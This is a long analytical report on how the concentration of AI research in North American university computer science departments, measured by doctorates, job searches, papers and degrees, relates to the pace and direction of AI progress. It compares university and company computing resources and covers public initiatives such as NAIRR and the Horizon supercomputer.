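# How the concentration of AI research in university computer science departments affects the pace and direction of AI progress

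## The question and how university research works

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the largest research specialty in the computer science departments of North American universities, judging by the doctorates they award. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* ranks AI and machine learning first among the specialties of new doctorates in 2025. It is part of the association's yearly Taulbee Survey of doctorate-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada. An earlier edition, which Inside Higher Ed covered in 2024, put the share at 28 percent. Yet hardly any leading AI systems come from these departments. The research institute Epoch AI listed 95 AI models as notable for 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies produced 87 of them on their own, universities produced one, and a few more came from joint projects.

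Universities put a great deal of effort into AI, though companies build the best systems. That effort might affect the pace of AI progress, meaning how soon AI systems gain new abilities. It might also affect the direction, meaning which methods researchers try and which problems, including safety problems, they work on. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Canada. This is a limitation because China now leads the world in both the number of AI publications and citations to them, and its departments may work differently.

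### Three meanings of concentration

Writers use "concentration" to mean three different things. This report is mainly about the share of a department's faculty, doctoral students, papers or money that goes to AI. Other writers mean the clustering of AI research in a few departments, or the split of AI research between universities and companies.

Suppose a country has ten computer science departments with 40 professors each, and 100 of those 400 professors work on AI. If every department has ten of them, AI's share is 25 percent everywhere and there is no clustering. If two departments employ only AI professors and the other eight divide the remaining 20 AI professors among them, the national share is still 25 percent, but the clustering is extreme. If companies employ another 900 AI researchers, universities have a tenth of the country's AI researchers, however the professors are spread.

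*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers on foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Academic institutions wrote most of the papers. The average university and the average company published about equally many, but output was very uneven within both groups, which suggests that the research is concentrated in the universities and companies that can pay for it. Companies make nearly all the notable models, however, so whether universities or companies lead depends on whether one counts papers or models.

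Research money is also concentrated. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that research spending rose sharply at the best-funded US computing departments in the latest year of the Taulbee Survey, but barely changed at those near the bottom. A high share of AI research probably means something different in a department that can buy computing power than in one that can't.

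### How a department does research

Each professor in a computer science department runs a separate research group, choosing its topics, recruiting doctoral students and looking for money. The department decides which field to hire in next, but it does not normally tell professors what to study once they arrive. Groups range from one or two students to more than ten, according to *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), the Computing Research Association's advice for people who evaluate researchers. Nobody sets a target for how much of a department's work is in AI, so that share results from many separate decisions about whom to hire, which students to admit, and what seems both interesting and fundable.

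Much of the money comes from grants. A professor writes a proposal to a funder such as the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that supports basic research. Other researchers review it, and the agency turns most proposals down. A grant pays for equipment and, above all, for doctoral students. In the United States, most doctoral students in computing are funded mainly through research assistantships, which pay them to work on a professor's project. A student has less freedom than the professor because the dissertation usually has to fit the grant.

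Allen and Taufer think grants also influence what professors study. Universities often treat funding as a sign of excellence in promotion decisions, so a junior professor may sensibly choose fundable work over what seems most important. Departments may also hire in fields that are attracting national funding, currently AI and quantum computing. This mechanism is plausible, but no one has measured how common it is. Allen and Taufer write partly from their own experience and call for surveys to find out.

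People who received US computer science doctorates in 2024 had taken a median of 5.7 years from the start of their doctoral programme, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*. A student who finished at that pace in mid-2026 began in the autumn of 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. When the field changes, a department's current professors and students can switch topics within months, but the extra students it admits in response will graduate five or six years later.

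Computer scientists publish their best work mainly at conferences, while other fields use journals. A committee of researchers reviews the submissions and may accept fewer than one in five. Hiring and promotion committees look at where a candidate has published and how often other researchers have cited the work. In *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), Amato, Daescu and colleagues urge those committees to give more weight to the quality of papers than to their number. They also concede that evaluators increasingly count papers because there are now too many to read.

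Counting papers favours fields that publish quickly. In some areas of computing, students publish two or three papers during their whole doctorate, while in others they publish several a year. A fast-publishing field will have a larger share of a department's papers than of its people, which is one reason to expect different measures of AI's share to disagree.

### How a company laboratory differs

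In a company laboratory, managers control a central budget and can put most of it behind a few projects. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this approach directly in a job advertisement, *Staff Research Engineer, Discovery Team*. The company expects the most valuable AI research to be "big science" and works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". Recruiting pages tend to flatter the company, but the duties listed fit this description. The engineer would turn prototypes into working systems and write software that spreads training across many machines. The team wants at least eight years of machine-learning research experience, more than any doctoral student has, and offers a salary that few grants could cover.

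Such teams are expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2026, although that total presumably covers serving customers as well as research.

A company can also keep its results to itself. Professors usually lose by hiding a good result because their careers depend on publication, but a company that publishes one may help its rivals. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) relayed press reports that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One of the researchers said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The transformer is the neural-network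 design that Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI later used in ChatGPT.

The Next Web (2025) quoted Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of a Norwegian AI startup, who feared that such limits would hold back technical advances. By June 2026, The Information (2026) was reporting that frontier AI companies were generally publishing less. Secrecy remains selective, though. In the count of foundation-model papers, Google and Microsoft each published more than any university. Companies now tend to withhold the details that outsiders would need to repeat the work. Stanford HAI found that developers did not release the training code for most of the notable models of 2025.

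Some professors hold joint posts with companies, many students spend time in company laboratories, and company researchers advise students. Amato and colleagues encourage these ties, which make it somewhat arbitrary whether a paper or person counts as "university" or "company".

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Notable models are a looser category. Epoch AI selects them by hand for being state of the art, historically important or highly cited, and Stanford HAI warns that the list is not exhaustive.

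The compute divide is the gap in computing power between company and university researchers. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. When a company does not disclose it, Epoch AI can estimate it from the hardware. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI can also count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data or, failing that, infer a figure from the model's test scores.

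Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. If a new training method needs half the operations for the same result, it is worth roughly as much as doubling the number of chips. This matters for universities because a department cannot buy ten thousand chips, but one of its students might find a better method. It is less clear whether anyone could tell that the method works at full scale without using a company's computers.

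Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. For example, the team in the Anthropic advertisement wants to build an "AI scientist" and is working on models' ability to operate computers. Safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm, for instance by testing whether a model will help someone plan an attack. Some research does both, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can make the model less harmful and also makes it a better product. Counts of safety research vary widely depending on whether the definition includes such work.

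Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Outsiders can then look inside the model and change it, which they cannot do with a closed model that they reach only through a company's servers. Some developers attach conditions, such as a ban on commercial use. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year. University groups that could never train a frontier model can therefore still study models fairly close to the frontier.

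### How a department could affect AI progress

University research most obviously influences AI through ideas, as when a professor and a student publish a method and a company adopts it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the intellectual foundations of generative AI to universities, but acknowledges that industry now dominates frontier research. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues against expecting universities to do the basic science while companies build the products, because basic and applied work overlap so heavily in AI. The transformer, for example, was basic research from a company that put it to use almost at once.

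A department also trains people, and most new computing PhD graduates whose jobs are known go to companies. A department could therefore speed up AI progress even if nobody used its papers. Fortune (2026) reports that a relatively small group of researchers and engineers has the experience to train and improve frontier models, and that their work can determine how quickly a laboratory advances. If so, a modest change in the supply of such people could matter a lot. How much departments affect that supply depends on how much of their skill these people learned at university rather than on the job.

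The remaining route is outside scrutiny, in which university researchers test companies' claims about their systems and look for harms that the companies missed or kept quiet about. Brookings gives the example of Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, who showed in 2018 that commercial face-recognition systems had racial and gender biases. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) frames the issue as whether universities keep enough capacity to do such work without depending on the firms they evaluate. Scrutiny probably affects the direction of AI more than its pace, though a damaging finding could also delay a product.

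People who study the subject weigh these routes differently, and four views cover most of the disagreement:

- Companies now set the pace, because frontier models require computing power, data and engineering teams that no department can afford.
- University ideas still set the pace, because companies build on methods that academics worked out and published, sometimes many years earlier.
- Universities matter mainly through the people they train, whose skills companies need whatever becomes of their dissertations.
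- Crowding into AI narrows research, because departments that all pursue the same few methods are less likely to find the next one.

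## How much of a computer science department's work goes to AI

AI accounts for between about a quarter and two fifths of computer science departments' work, depending on the measure. It makes up around 30 percent or less of doctorates and job advertisements, and 41 percent of published papers. Better data would narrow this range but probably not eliminate it, because AI researchers tend to publish faster than their colleagues and people in other fields now use AI methods.

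The usual figures on research funding don't show how much of a department's work goes to AI, because they give only the sources of the money. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) shows that the National Science Foundation supplied 34.9 percent of US departments' outside funding in 2021 and companies supplied 12.1 percent, but it doesn't divide the total among research fields.

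### Doctorates

Stanford HAI also has the longest series on doctorates. AI specialists made up 10.2 percent of new computer science PhDs in 2010, 14.9 percent in 2020 and 19.1 percent in 2021. The data come from the Taulbee Survey, which includes Canada, so they probably cover North America, as in Stanford HAI's chart, and not just US universities, as in its list of highlights. The share rose almost as much between 2020 and 2021 as in the previous ten years, which suggests that something besides students' interests changed, perhaps the mix of departments that replied to the survey.

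The total number of computer science doctorates barely changed, going from 1,929 in 2012 to 1,893 in 2021. Applying the AI shares to those totals gives about 200 AI doctorates in 2012 and 360 in 2021, while the number in all other specialties combined fell from about 1,730 to 1,530.

The next figure people usually quote is 28 percent, for degrees from 2022–23, from the Taulbee edition that Inside Higher Ed covered in 2024. It doesn't belong in the same series as the 19.1 percent because it counts doctorates in computer engineering and information as well as computer science. Those extra fields probably contain less AI, so including them should have lowered the share. The apparent rise of nine points in two years therefore needs some other explanation.

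*Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) counts 2,352 computing doctorates in 2023–24, of which 545 were in AI and machine learning. That is 23 percent of all the doctorates, or 30 percent of those with a known specialty. The number with an unknown specialty was also 545, and some of these may also have been in AI.

The 30 percent figure is probably closer to the truth. For 406 of the 545 graduates with unknown specialties, the department didn't know the graduate's job either, so missing paperwork is a more likely explanation than dissertations that were hard to classify. If so, their mix of specialties should be roughly the same as everyone else's. The 28 percent for the year before probably also excluded the unknowns, because otherwise AI's share would have dropped five points in a year. If the 19.1 percent for 2021 included them, part of the apparent increase comes from the difference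 in counting.

A slower rise also fits the growth rates. Boston's *AI in Academia*, a commentary on Stanford HAI's 2026 report, gives a 22 percent increase in new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada from 2022 to 2024. Combining the yearly increases reported by Inside Higher Ed and by Siek and Batten gives growth of about 12 percent for all computing doctorates over roughly the same period. Those two rates would raise AI's share from, say, 27 percent to 30 percent.

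AI's share also depends heavily on what counts as AI. The Taulbee Survey has a separate category for robotics and vision, with 107 doctorates in 2023–24, although many vision researchers would call their work AI. Including that category raises AI's share of doctorates with a known specialty to 36 percent. A student who builds databases for training AI models might also count under databases rather than AI.

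AI was still the largest specialty in the Computing Research Association's figures for 2025. But doctorates take so long that even these figures can't yet show how many students entered the field because of ChatGPT.

### Faculty searches

Job advertisements are a more current measure. Craig Wills, a computer scientist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, has tracked them for over a decade. *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (Wills, 2023) covers advertisements for tenure-track posts starting in 2024. They appeared on four job sites and a mailing list between August and mid-November 2023, and came from 423 institutions, nearly all in the United States.

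Wills counts each position once and divides it equally among the topics in the advertisement. An advertisement for one person in AI, security, robotics or theory adds a quarter of a position to each topic. When an advertisement mentions "multiple positions" without a number, Wills assumes four at institutions with a top-100 US graduate programme and three elsewhere. The total is 879 positions (865 in the abstract), of which 640 listed preferred topics.

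AI, data mining and machine learning together accounted for 21 percent of positions, up from 18 percent a year earlier and the highest share in the ten years of the study. Security came next with 18 percent. A broader group that adds data science and databases reached 34 percent. That group still excludes computer vision and robotics, so here too the choice of which fields count as AI could change the share by several points.

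Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* reports 588 positions at 311 institutions in 2026, with 29 percent of the positions in AI, data mining or machine learning. These figures appear to come from a later round of Wills's study, since the category has the same name and the reported 33 percent fall since 2024 matches a starting point of 879. The article also claims that nearly half of the positions target AI-related fields, but it seems to reach that figure by including the 21 percent in security, which is a separate field.

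AI's share of advertised positions rose from 21 to 29 percent in two years, but the number of AI positions probably fell, from about 185 (21 percent of 879) to about 171 (29 percent of 588). AI's share seems to have grown because departments cut back much more on other fields, where positions fell 40 percent, from roughly 694 to 417. These numbers are rough because many advertisements name no field, and the calculation assumes that those posts divide in the same way as the others.

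Advertisements also differ from hires, as Wills points out. According to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, computing departments filled 78 percent of the assistant professorships they tried to fill in 2025. When a position of any kind stayed empty, the most common reason was that candidates had turned down the offer. AI candidates plausibly have the best alternatives, though these data don't show this. If they do, AI's share of hires will be lower than its share of searches.

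Hiring also changes a department slowly. The median department in the survey lost two faculty members in 2025. Suppose a department of 50, a quarter of them in AI, replaces two people a year and gives 29 percent of the new posts to AI. After ten years it would have gained less than one AI professor. If the real share of faculty time going to AI has risen quickly, it is mostly because existing professors changed topics, which would not show up in a count of faculty searches.

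### Papers

AI made up 40.9 percent of the world's computer science publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's count. The number of AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. The count covers English-language work in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications.

A program called the CSO Classifier identifies which publications are about AI. It compares each paper's title, abstract and similar information with a map of 15,000 computer science topics and the relations among them. First it looks for exact matches, so an abstract containing "convolutional neural network" gets that topic. Then it finds topics that the abstract implies without naming them, using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words have similar lists. Finally it discards topics that don't fit with the rest and adds the broader areas that the remaining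 topics belong to.

The last step broadens what counts as AI. If a paper on computer networks uses a neural network to predict traffic, the classifier could tag it with "neural networks", and from there with machine learning, even if its authors are interested in AI only as a tool. Counting such papers is reasonable for measuring how far AI methods have spread, but 40.9 percent is almost certainly too high as a measure of how many people are trying to improve AI.

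The figure also includes work done outside computer science departments. Universities wrote 68.1 percent of the AI publications whose authors had a known affiliation, and the rest came mostly from government institutions and companies. University authors include physicians and engineers as well as computer scientists. The count is also worldwide, while the figures for doctorates and searches are essentially North American, so geography may explain some of the gap between 30 and 41 percent.

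### Degree programmes

Teaching matters here because student demand is one of a department's main arguments for hiring more professors. *College Students Flock to a New Major* (Currier, 2025) cites a New York Times report that dozens of US universities and colleges had announced AI departments, majors and other programmes within two years. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology created its major in AI and decision-making in 2022. Wentworth, a technology institute in Boston, planned to admit the first students to a bachelor's degree in applied AI in autumn 2026.

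Separate AI degrees are still unusual in the departments that train researchers. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* has 2025 figures from about 136 departments with doctoral programmes. Sixteen offered an AI bachelor's degree and 25 more were planning one, while 21 offered an AI master's degree and 19 more were planning one. Only four offered an AI doctorate and five more were planning one, so nearly all future AI researchers will still earn their doctorates in computer science or a neighbouring field.

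Counts of AI degrees leave out the AI courses within ordinary computer science degrees, where most of the teaching presumably happens. They also rise when universities rename existing programmes as AI degrees. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that the number of AI master's graduates in the United States nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023. Most of the 2023 graduates would have enrolled before ChatGPT came out, so a sudden rush of students is unlikely to explain the increase, and universities may have renamed existing programmes. The following year, the number of master's graduates in AI software fields rose more slowly, by 17 percent, according to Stanford HAI.

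New AI degrees can lower the computer science figures when universities count their students separately. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows that computer science enrolment at US four-year universities fell by 11 percent between 2024 and 2025, which may partly reflect students moving to such degrees. In the Taulbee Survey, only 22 of the 58 departments that answered the question said they included AI bachelor's students in their totals, though some of the other 36 may have had none to include.

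### One department, several answers

A hypothetical department shows how far the measures can diverge even with perfect data. It has 50 professors, 15 of whom list AI as their main area. Each of these 15 supervises five doctoral students and publishes six papers a year, all at AI conferences. The other 35 work in other areas, such as systems, theory and security, and each supervises three doctoral students and publishes three papers a year.

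Twelve of those 35 have started to use machine learning. Between them they send 20 papers a year to AI conferences. Another 20 papers from outside the AI group use neural networks but appear at conferences in their authors' own fields.

| What one counts | AI | Whole department | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professors whose declared area is AI | 15 | 50 | 30% |
| Doctoral students of those professors | 75 | 180 | 42% |
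| Professors with any paper at an AI conference | 27 | 50 | 54% |
| Papers at AI conferences | 110 | 195 | 56% |
| Papers that a text classifier labels as AI | 130 | 195 | 67% |

The 15 AI professors are 30 percent of the faculty, but they publish faster than their colleagues and write 90 of the department's 195 papers, or 46 percent. Colleagues in other fields write another 20 AI papers, which raises AI's share to 56 percent. A university could therefore truthfully describe the department as less than a third AI, counting faculty, or more than half, counting papers.

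The counts of declared AI professors and their students are probably the best guide to the pace of AI progress, because many of the papers from other fields apply AI to some other problem without improving AI itself. But these counts leave out people in other fields whose work does improve AI. For example, a systems professor might find a way to train models on cheaper hardware, which could matter more to AI than most papers at AI conferences.

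### How far AI research clusters in a few departments

National shares don't show whether AI work is spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Counts of notable models give a rough indication. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford HAI credits Stanford and Tsinghua with 26 notable models each, Carnegie Mellon with 25, Berkeley with 20, the University of Washington with 19, Oxford with 17 and MIT with 15. New York University, with 11, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with 10, are the only other universities among the 20 most prolific organisations.

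These counts exaggerate what the universities did alone. In 2025 Tsinghua contributed to four notable models and the University of Illinois to three, but universities produced only one that year without outside partners. Most of the seven must have been joint projects, so the list partly shows which universities have good connections to companies.

The most-cited papers seem less concentrated in a few institutions than notable models are. Stanford, the leading university, contributed to seven of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024. A much-cited paper can be a survey or a clever method that needed little computing power, so one would expect such papers to come from more places.

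AI jobs are also concentrated in research departments. In Wills's data for 2024, 90 institutions with top-ranked graduate programmes made up 21 percent of the institutions recruiting but offered 37 percent of the positions, and AI was the field they wanted most. At colleges that award only bachelor's degrees, AI came third, after security and data science. Research funding may reinforce the pattern. In 2021, the median private department in the US spent $9.7 million of outside research money, compared with $5.7 million for the median public department. The two had been about equal in 2011.

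Individual universities are usually compared on CSRankings, which ranks departments by their professors' papers at selective conferences. Academic Jobs reports that Peking University ranked first in the CSRankings AI category in 2026. The ranking measures how much AI research a department produces, so a very large department with an ordinary AI share can rank first, far above a small one that works only on AI.

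### Fewer professors and new students in 2025

These shares are of a total that has begun to shrink. In 2025 the Taulbee Survey recorded fewer assistant, associate and full professors than the year before, the first time since at least 2020 that all three ranks fell together. Among 89 departments that reported every year, assistant professors fell 6.6 percent to 1,100, associate professors fell 1.1 percent to 908, and full professors fell 5.4 percent to 1,310, according to the Computing Research Association.

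This drop is a little hard to reconcile with other numbers from the survey. Departments reported filling 360 tenure-track positions in 2025 and losing 267 faculty members of all kinds, which ought to mean growth. The two sets of departments aren't identical, and some new professors may not have arrived when their departments responded. The association also moved the survey to a new platform that year, which could have changed how departments counted. A second year of decline would be stronger evidence of a real drop, but departments expected to have 11.5 percent more assistant professors a year later.

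The fall in new doctoral students is clearer. Among 63 departments with complete records, 1,446 people began computer science doctorates in 2025, 15 percent fewer than in 2024 but still 17.8 percent more than in 2020. Across all departments that replied, the number of newly admitted students fell by 22 percent, from 3,602 in 2024 to 2,803 in 2025, but the set of departments changed between the two years. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* explains that larger and more research-intensive departments may report more consistently than others, so changes in who answers can look like changes in the field. Of the 226 departments and schools that the association invited, 141 took part.

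Enrolment fell even though applications increased. International applications to the 63 departments rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones grew too. The Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the fall in enrolment. Funding probably also played a part. Slashdot's *Research Universities Are Admitting Fewer PhDs, a Bad Sign For Science* relays a New York Times report that more than 50 leading US research universities admitted 15 percent fewer doctoral students across all fields for autumn 2026, partly because federal funding had become unpredictable.

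For now there are more doctoral students than ever. The same 63 departments had 10,056 computer science doctoral students in 2025. They awarded a record 1,351 doctorates that year, 16.1 percent more than the year before, because the large groups admitted around 2021 are finishing. Most of the smaller group admitted in 2025 will graduate around 2031.

These counts don't separate AI from other fields, and AI may have lost fewer students than other fields did, as seems to have happened with job searches. Its share could then rise even as fewer people do AI research. For example, if AI's share of new doctoral students rose from 30 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025 while the total fell by 15 percent, about 6 percent fewer people would have started doctorates in AI.

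## The view that companies now set the pace

If companies set the pace of AI progress, the share of a university computer science department that works on AI hardly affects when AI systems gain new abilities. A department that went from 30 to 50 percent AI would publish more AI papers, but the next frontier model would come out at about the same time. Progress at the frontier depends on training very large models and on running experiments at close to that scale. Universities can afford neither, and hiring more AI professors doesn't change that. More hiring could leave each researcher with less computing power, because more people would share the same computers.

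### Who trains the notable models

Companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Companies and universities produced five together, universities produced one alone, and other organisations produced two. Most companies are minor players too. OpenAI (19 models), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95.

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* explains how its staff choose the notable models. Someone must actually have trained the model, so a purely theoretical proposal doesn't qualify. The model must also meet at least one of these tests:

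- more than 5,000 citations
- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- historical significance
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost of over $1 million, or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater

Staff can add other models that they judge equally notable.

The tests for users and cost favour companies, since few university groups have a million users or a million dollars for one training run. Timing may also favour companies. Epoch AI usually adds a prominent launch within days but can take months to add a lesser-known model, and Stanford HAI took its figures from the database in February 2026. A university paper from 2025 would also have had little time to collect 5,000 citations. The university total will therefore probably rise a little, but these biases are unlikely to explain a ratio of 87 to one.

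An older study, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), supports this. It removed one of the biases by leaving out models that qualified as notable only because many people used them, and it still found a steep decline. Among the quarter of its 650 models that used the most training compute for their time, the share produced by university laboratories fell from about 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers produced around 81 percent of these large models.

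AI's share of new computer science doctorates nearly doubled between 2010 and 2021, but training more AI researchers did not keep universities among the builders of the largest models. It may still have sped up the field in other ways that a count of large models wouldn't show.

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Teams with company authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. About 30 percent of the company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped university teams. This gap is much smaller than the one at the frontier, probably because most conference papers describe modest experiments, even when company researchers write them. Among large models that learn by predicting missing parts of their data, as language models do, the biggest from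 a university-led team had used less than 1 percent of the compute of the biggest from a company, and the university team had needed a US national laboratory's supercomputers to train theirs.

The compute divide has also coincided with a change in who works on what. Among the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, university-only teams' share of research fell most between 2012 and 2021 in the subfields where abstracts increasingly mentioned GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), large scale and similar terms. Rising costs may have driven universities out of those subfields, or companies may have expanded fastest where scale was starting to improve results, which would lower universities' share even if their output didn't fall.

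The divide may be narrower in China. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable fraction of the large models made outside companies, and that state-sponsored laboratories there offered unusually generous funding and computing power. So the case that universities can't compete is strongest for North America and Europe.

### Computing power, data and talent

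Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson gave the best-known explanation for the shift in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They argue that modern AI research needs computing power, data and talented people, and that companies have far more of all three than universities.

Their evidence on computing power is mostly indirect. In 2021, company models tested on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, were on average 29 times larger than university models. They also cite Canada's national computing platform, where academic demand for GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013. In recent years the platform could meet only 20 percent of that demand.

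Companies get data from running popular products. A company with a chatbot, for example, can often learn from millions of real requests and from how people react to the answers, while a university group has nothing comparable. The Brookings piece uses the example of WhatsApp, whose users sent roughly 100 billion messages a day in 2020. This is probably a weaker example, because WhatsApp encrypts private messages so that the company can't read them.

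Companies hire most new AI PhDs, but the argument about talent also depends on how people learn to train large models. Much of the skill is unwritten know-how that they acquire by doing the work. If so, a university can't catch up just by reading papers or buying chips.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson then show that companies' share of results also grew. Companies made 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, a company had the leading model 26 percent of the time in 2013 and 90 percent of the time in 2022. The benchmark figures include models that companies built with universities, so they somewhat overstate what companies did alone.

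Other sciences have coped with expensive research by dividing the work. In drug development, university researchers can identify a promising target at reasonable cost, and companies then pay for the clinical trials. Thompson doubts that AI research can be divided this way. *Study*, an article by Eastwood for MIT's business school, quotes him as saying "you can't break it apart in an easy way". To add a new ability to ChatGPT, for instance, a researcher has to build on the whole model, which OpenAI owns and few others could afford to experiment on.

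This view is perhaps too strong. A student can try out a new training method on a small model and leave the expensive large-scale test to a company. Whether that works depends on how often small-scale results hold up at large scale and whether a company tests them.

### What a university group can train

University researchers can train more than they often assume, though still very little by frontier standards. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions about the computing power they could use for a project. They typically had one to eight GPUs for several days, and some could keep them for weeks. Eighty-five percent had no budget for cloud computing, and some of those who relied on their university's machines waited two or three days for a turn. Respondents were recruited by word of mouth and social media, so the small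 sample may not be representative.

An earlier survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), similarly found that 62 percent of the language researchers it covered had access to fewer than eight GPUs, and 2.2 percent had access to 1,000 or more. Some respondents worked at companies, where many researchers also have far less computing power than frontier work requires.

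Khandelwal and colleagues then timed a few steps of training for several well-known models on such hardware, tried many combinations of software settings, and worked out how long the full training would take. One of the models was Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. A machine with four Nvidia A100 chips, costing about $85,000, would have needed 41 days to train it with standard settings and 18 days with the best ones.

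A well-equipped group can manage that, but larger models soon become impractical. Training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days on the same four chips. Eight of the faster H100 chips could do it in 32 days, but only a tenth of the respondents had access to any H100s in 2024.

Even in the successful case, the four A100s would perform only about 2 × 10^21 operations if they ran at full speed for all 18 days. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's frontier model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many.

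Shared public machines are much bigger. The largest in US academia is Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin. Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reports that Horizon's 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, part of a National Science Foundation investment of over $400 million, were running by July 2026. The center planned to open this first part for regular use in autumn 2026, according to Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Horizon*. UT Austin (2025) says it has more AI computing power than any other university, with over 5,000 GPUs, but most of these are in Horizon, which it shares with researchers across the country.

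Company sites are much larger. Epoch AI measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Its *AI data centers updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had reached 764,000 H100 equivalents by late October 2026. The same page implies that one recent Blackwell chip equals about 2.5 H100s. Horizon's chips are probably similar, so the whole machine would equal around 10,000 H100s.

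| Computing resource | Who shares it | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical university project, 2024 | One researcher or project | 1–8 GPUs, for days |
| National Research Platform, 2026 | Users at universities, colleges, museums, libraries and health centres | Over 1,400 GPUs, spread over 84 organisations |
| Horizon, 2026 | US researchers in all sciences | 4,000 GPUs, or about 10,000 H100 equivalents |
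| OpenAI's Abilene site, October 2026 | OpenAI | 764,000 H100 equivalents |

The National Research Platform (2026) pools equipment that universities and other institutions already own, so its chips are spread across many sites. That makes it better suited to teaching and small experiments than to a large training run, in which thousands of chips must exchange data constantly.

If all of Horizon's GPUs worked on a single model at 40 percent of their full speed, they could match GPT-4's training compute in about two months, compared with less than a day for the Abilene site. American academics therefore have enough hardware to train a model on the scale of the 2023 frontier, but they would have to take Horizon away from its other users, including the astronomers, earthquake scientists and particle physicists who helped to design it.

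Some other countries have given their universities comparable resources. Khandelwal and colleagues report that a Swiss initiative was about to provide 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities, about as much computing power as Horizon, for a much smaller population.

Governments also struggle to build machines that keep up. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would grow about 35-fold in the three years a government might take to fund and build a new machine. By November 2026, the largest site was in Indiana, where Amazon runs it for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

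Because of these limits, a department that increases its share of AI researchers can leave each of them with fewer resources. Suppose a department has 80 GPUs and 20 doctoral students in AI, or four GPUs per student. If it doubles the number of AI students without buying more GPUs, each student has two. The department will probably produce more papers, but it will be less able to run the experiments that matter most to frontier developers. New professors often bring grants and equipment, so the drop would rarely be this large.

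### Public money

In 2021, US government agencies other than the Defense Department allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, according to Eastwood. Google had spent about as much on its DeepMind laboratory in 2019. The imbalance has since grown, and Epoch AI puts the cost of the Abilene site alone at $23.4 billion.

The main US attempt to narrow the gap is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. The plan called for $2.6 billion over six years when Brookings described it. A pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure.

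In September 2026 the NSF announced $35 million over five years for a center to run the programme (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). The center will train users, coordinate the organisations that supply the computers, and operate a website where researchers can find resources. The award isn't directly comparable with the $2.6 billion plan, because it doesn't cover the computers, and the NSF pays for machines such as Horizon separately. But even with the Horizon investment added, the total is less than a fifth of the $2.6 billion.

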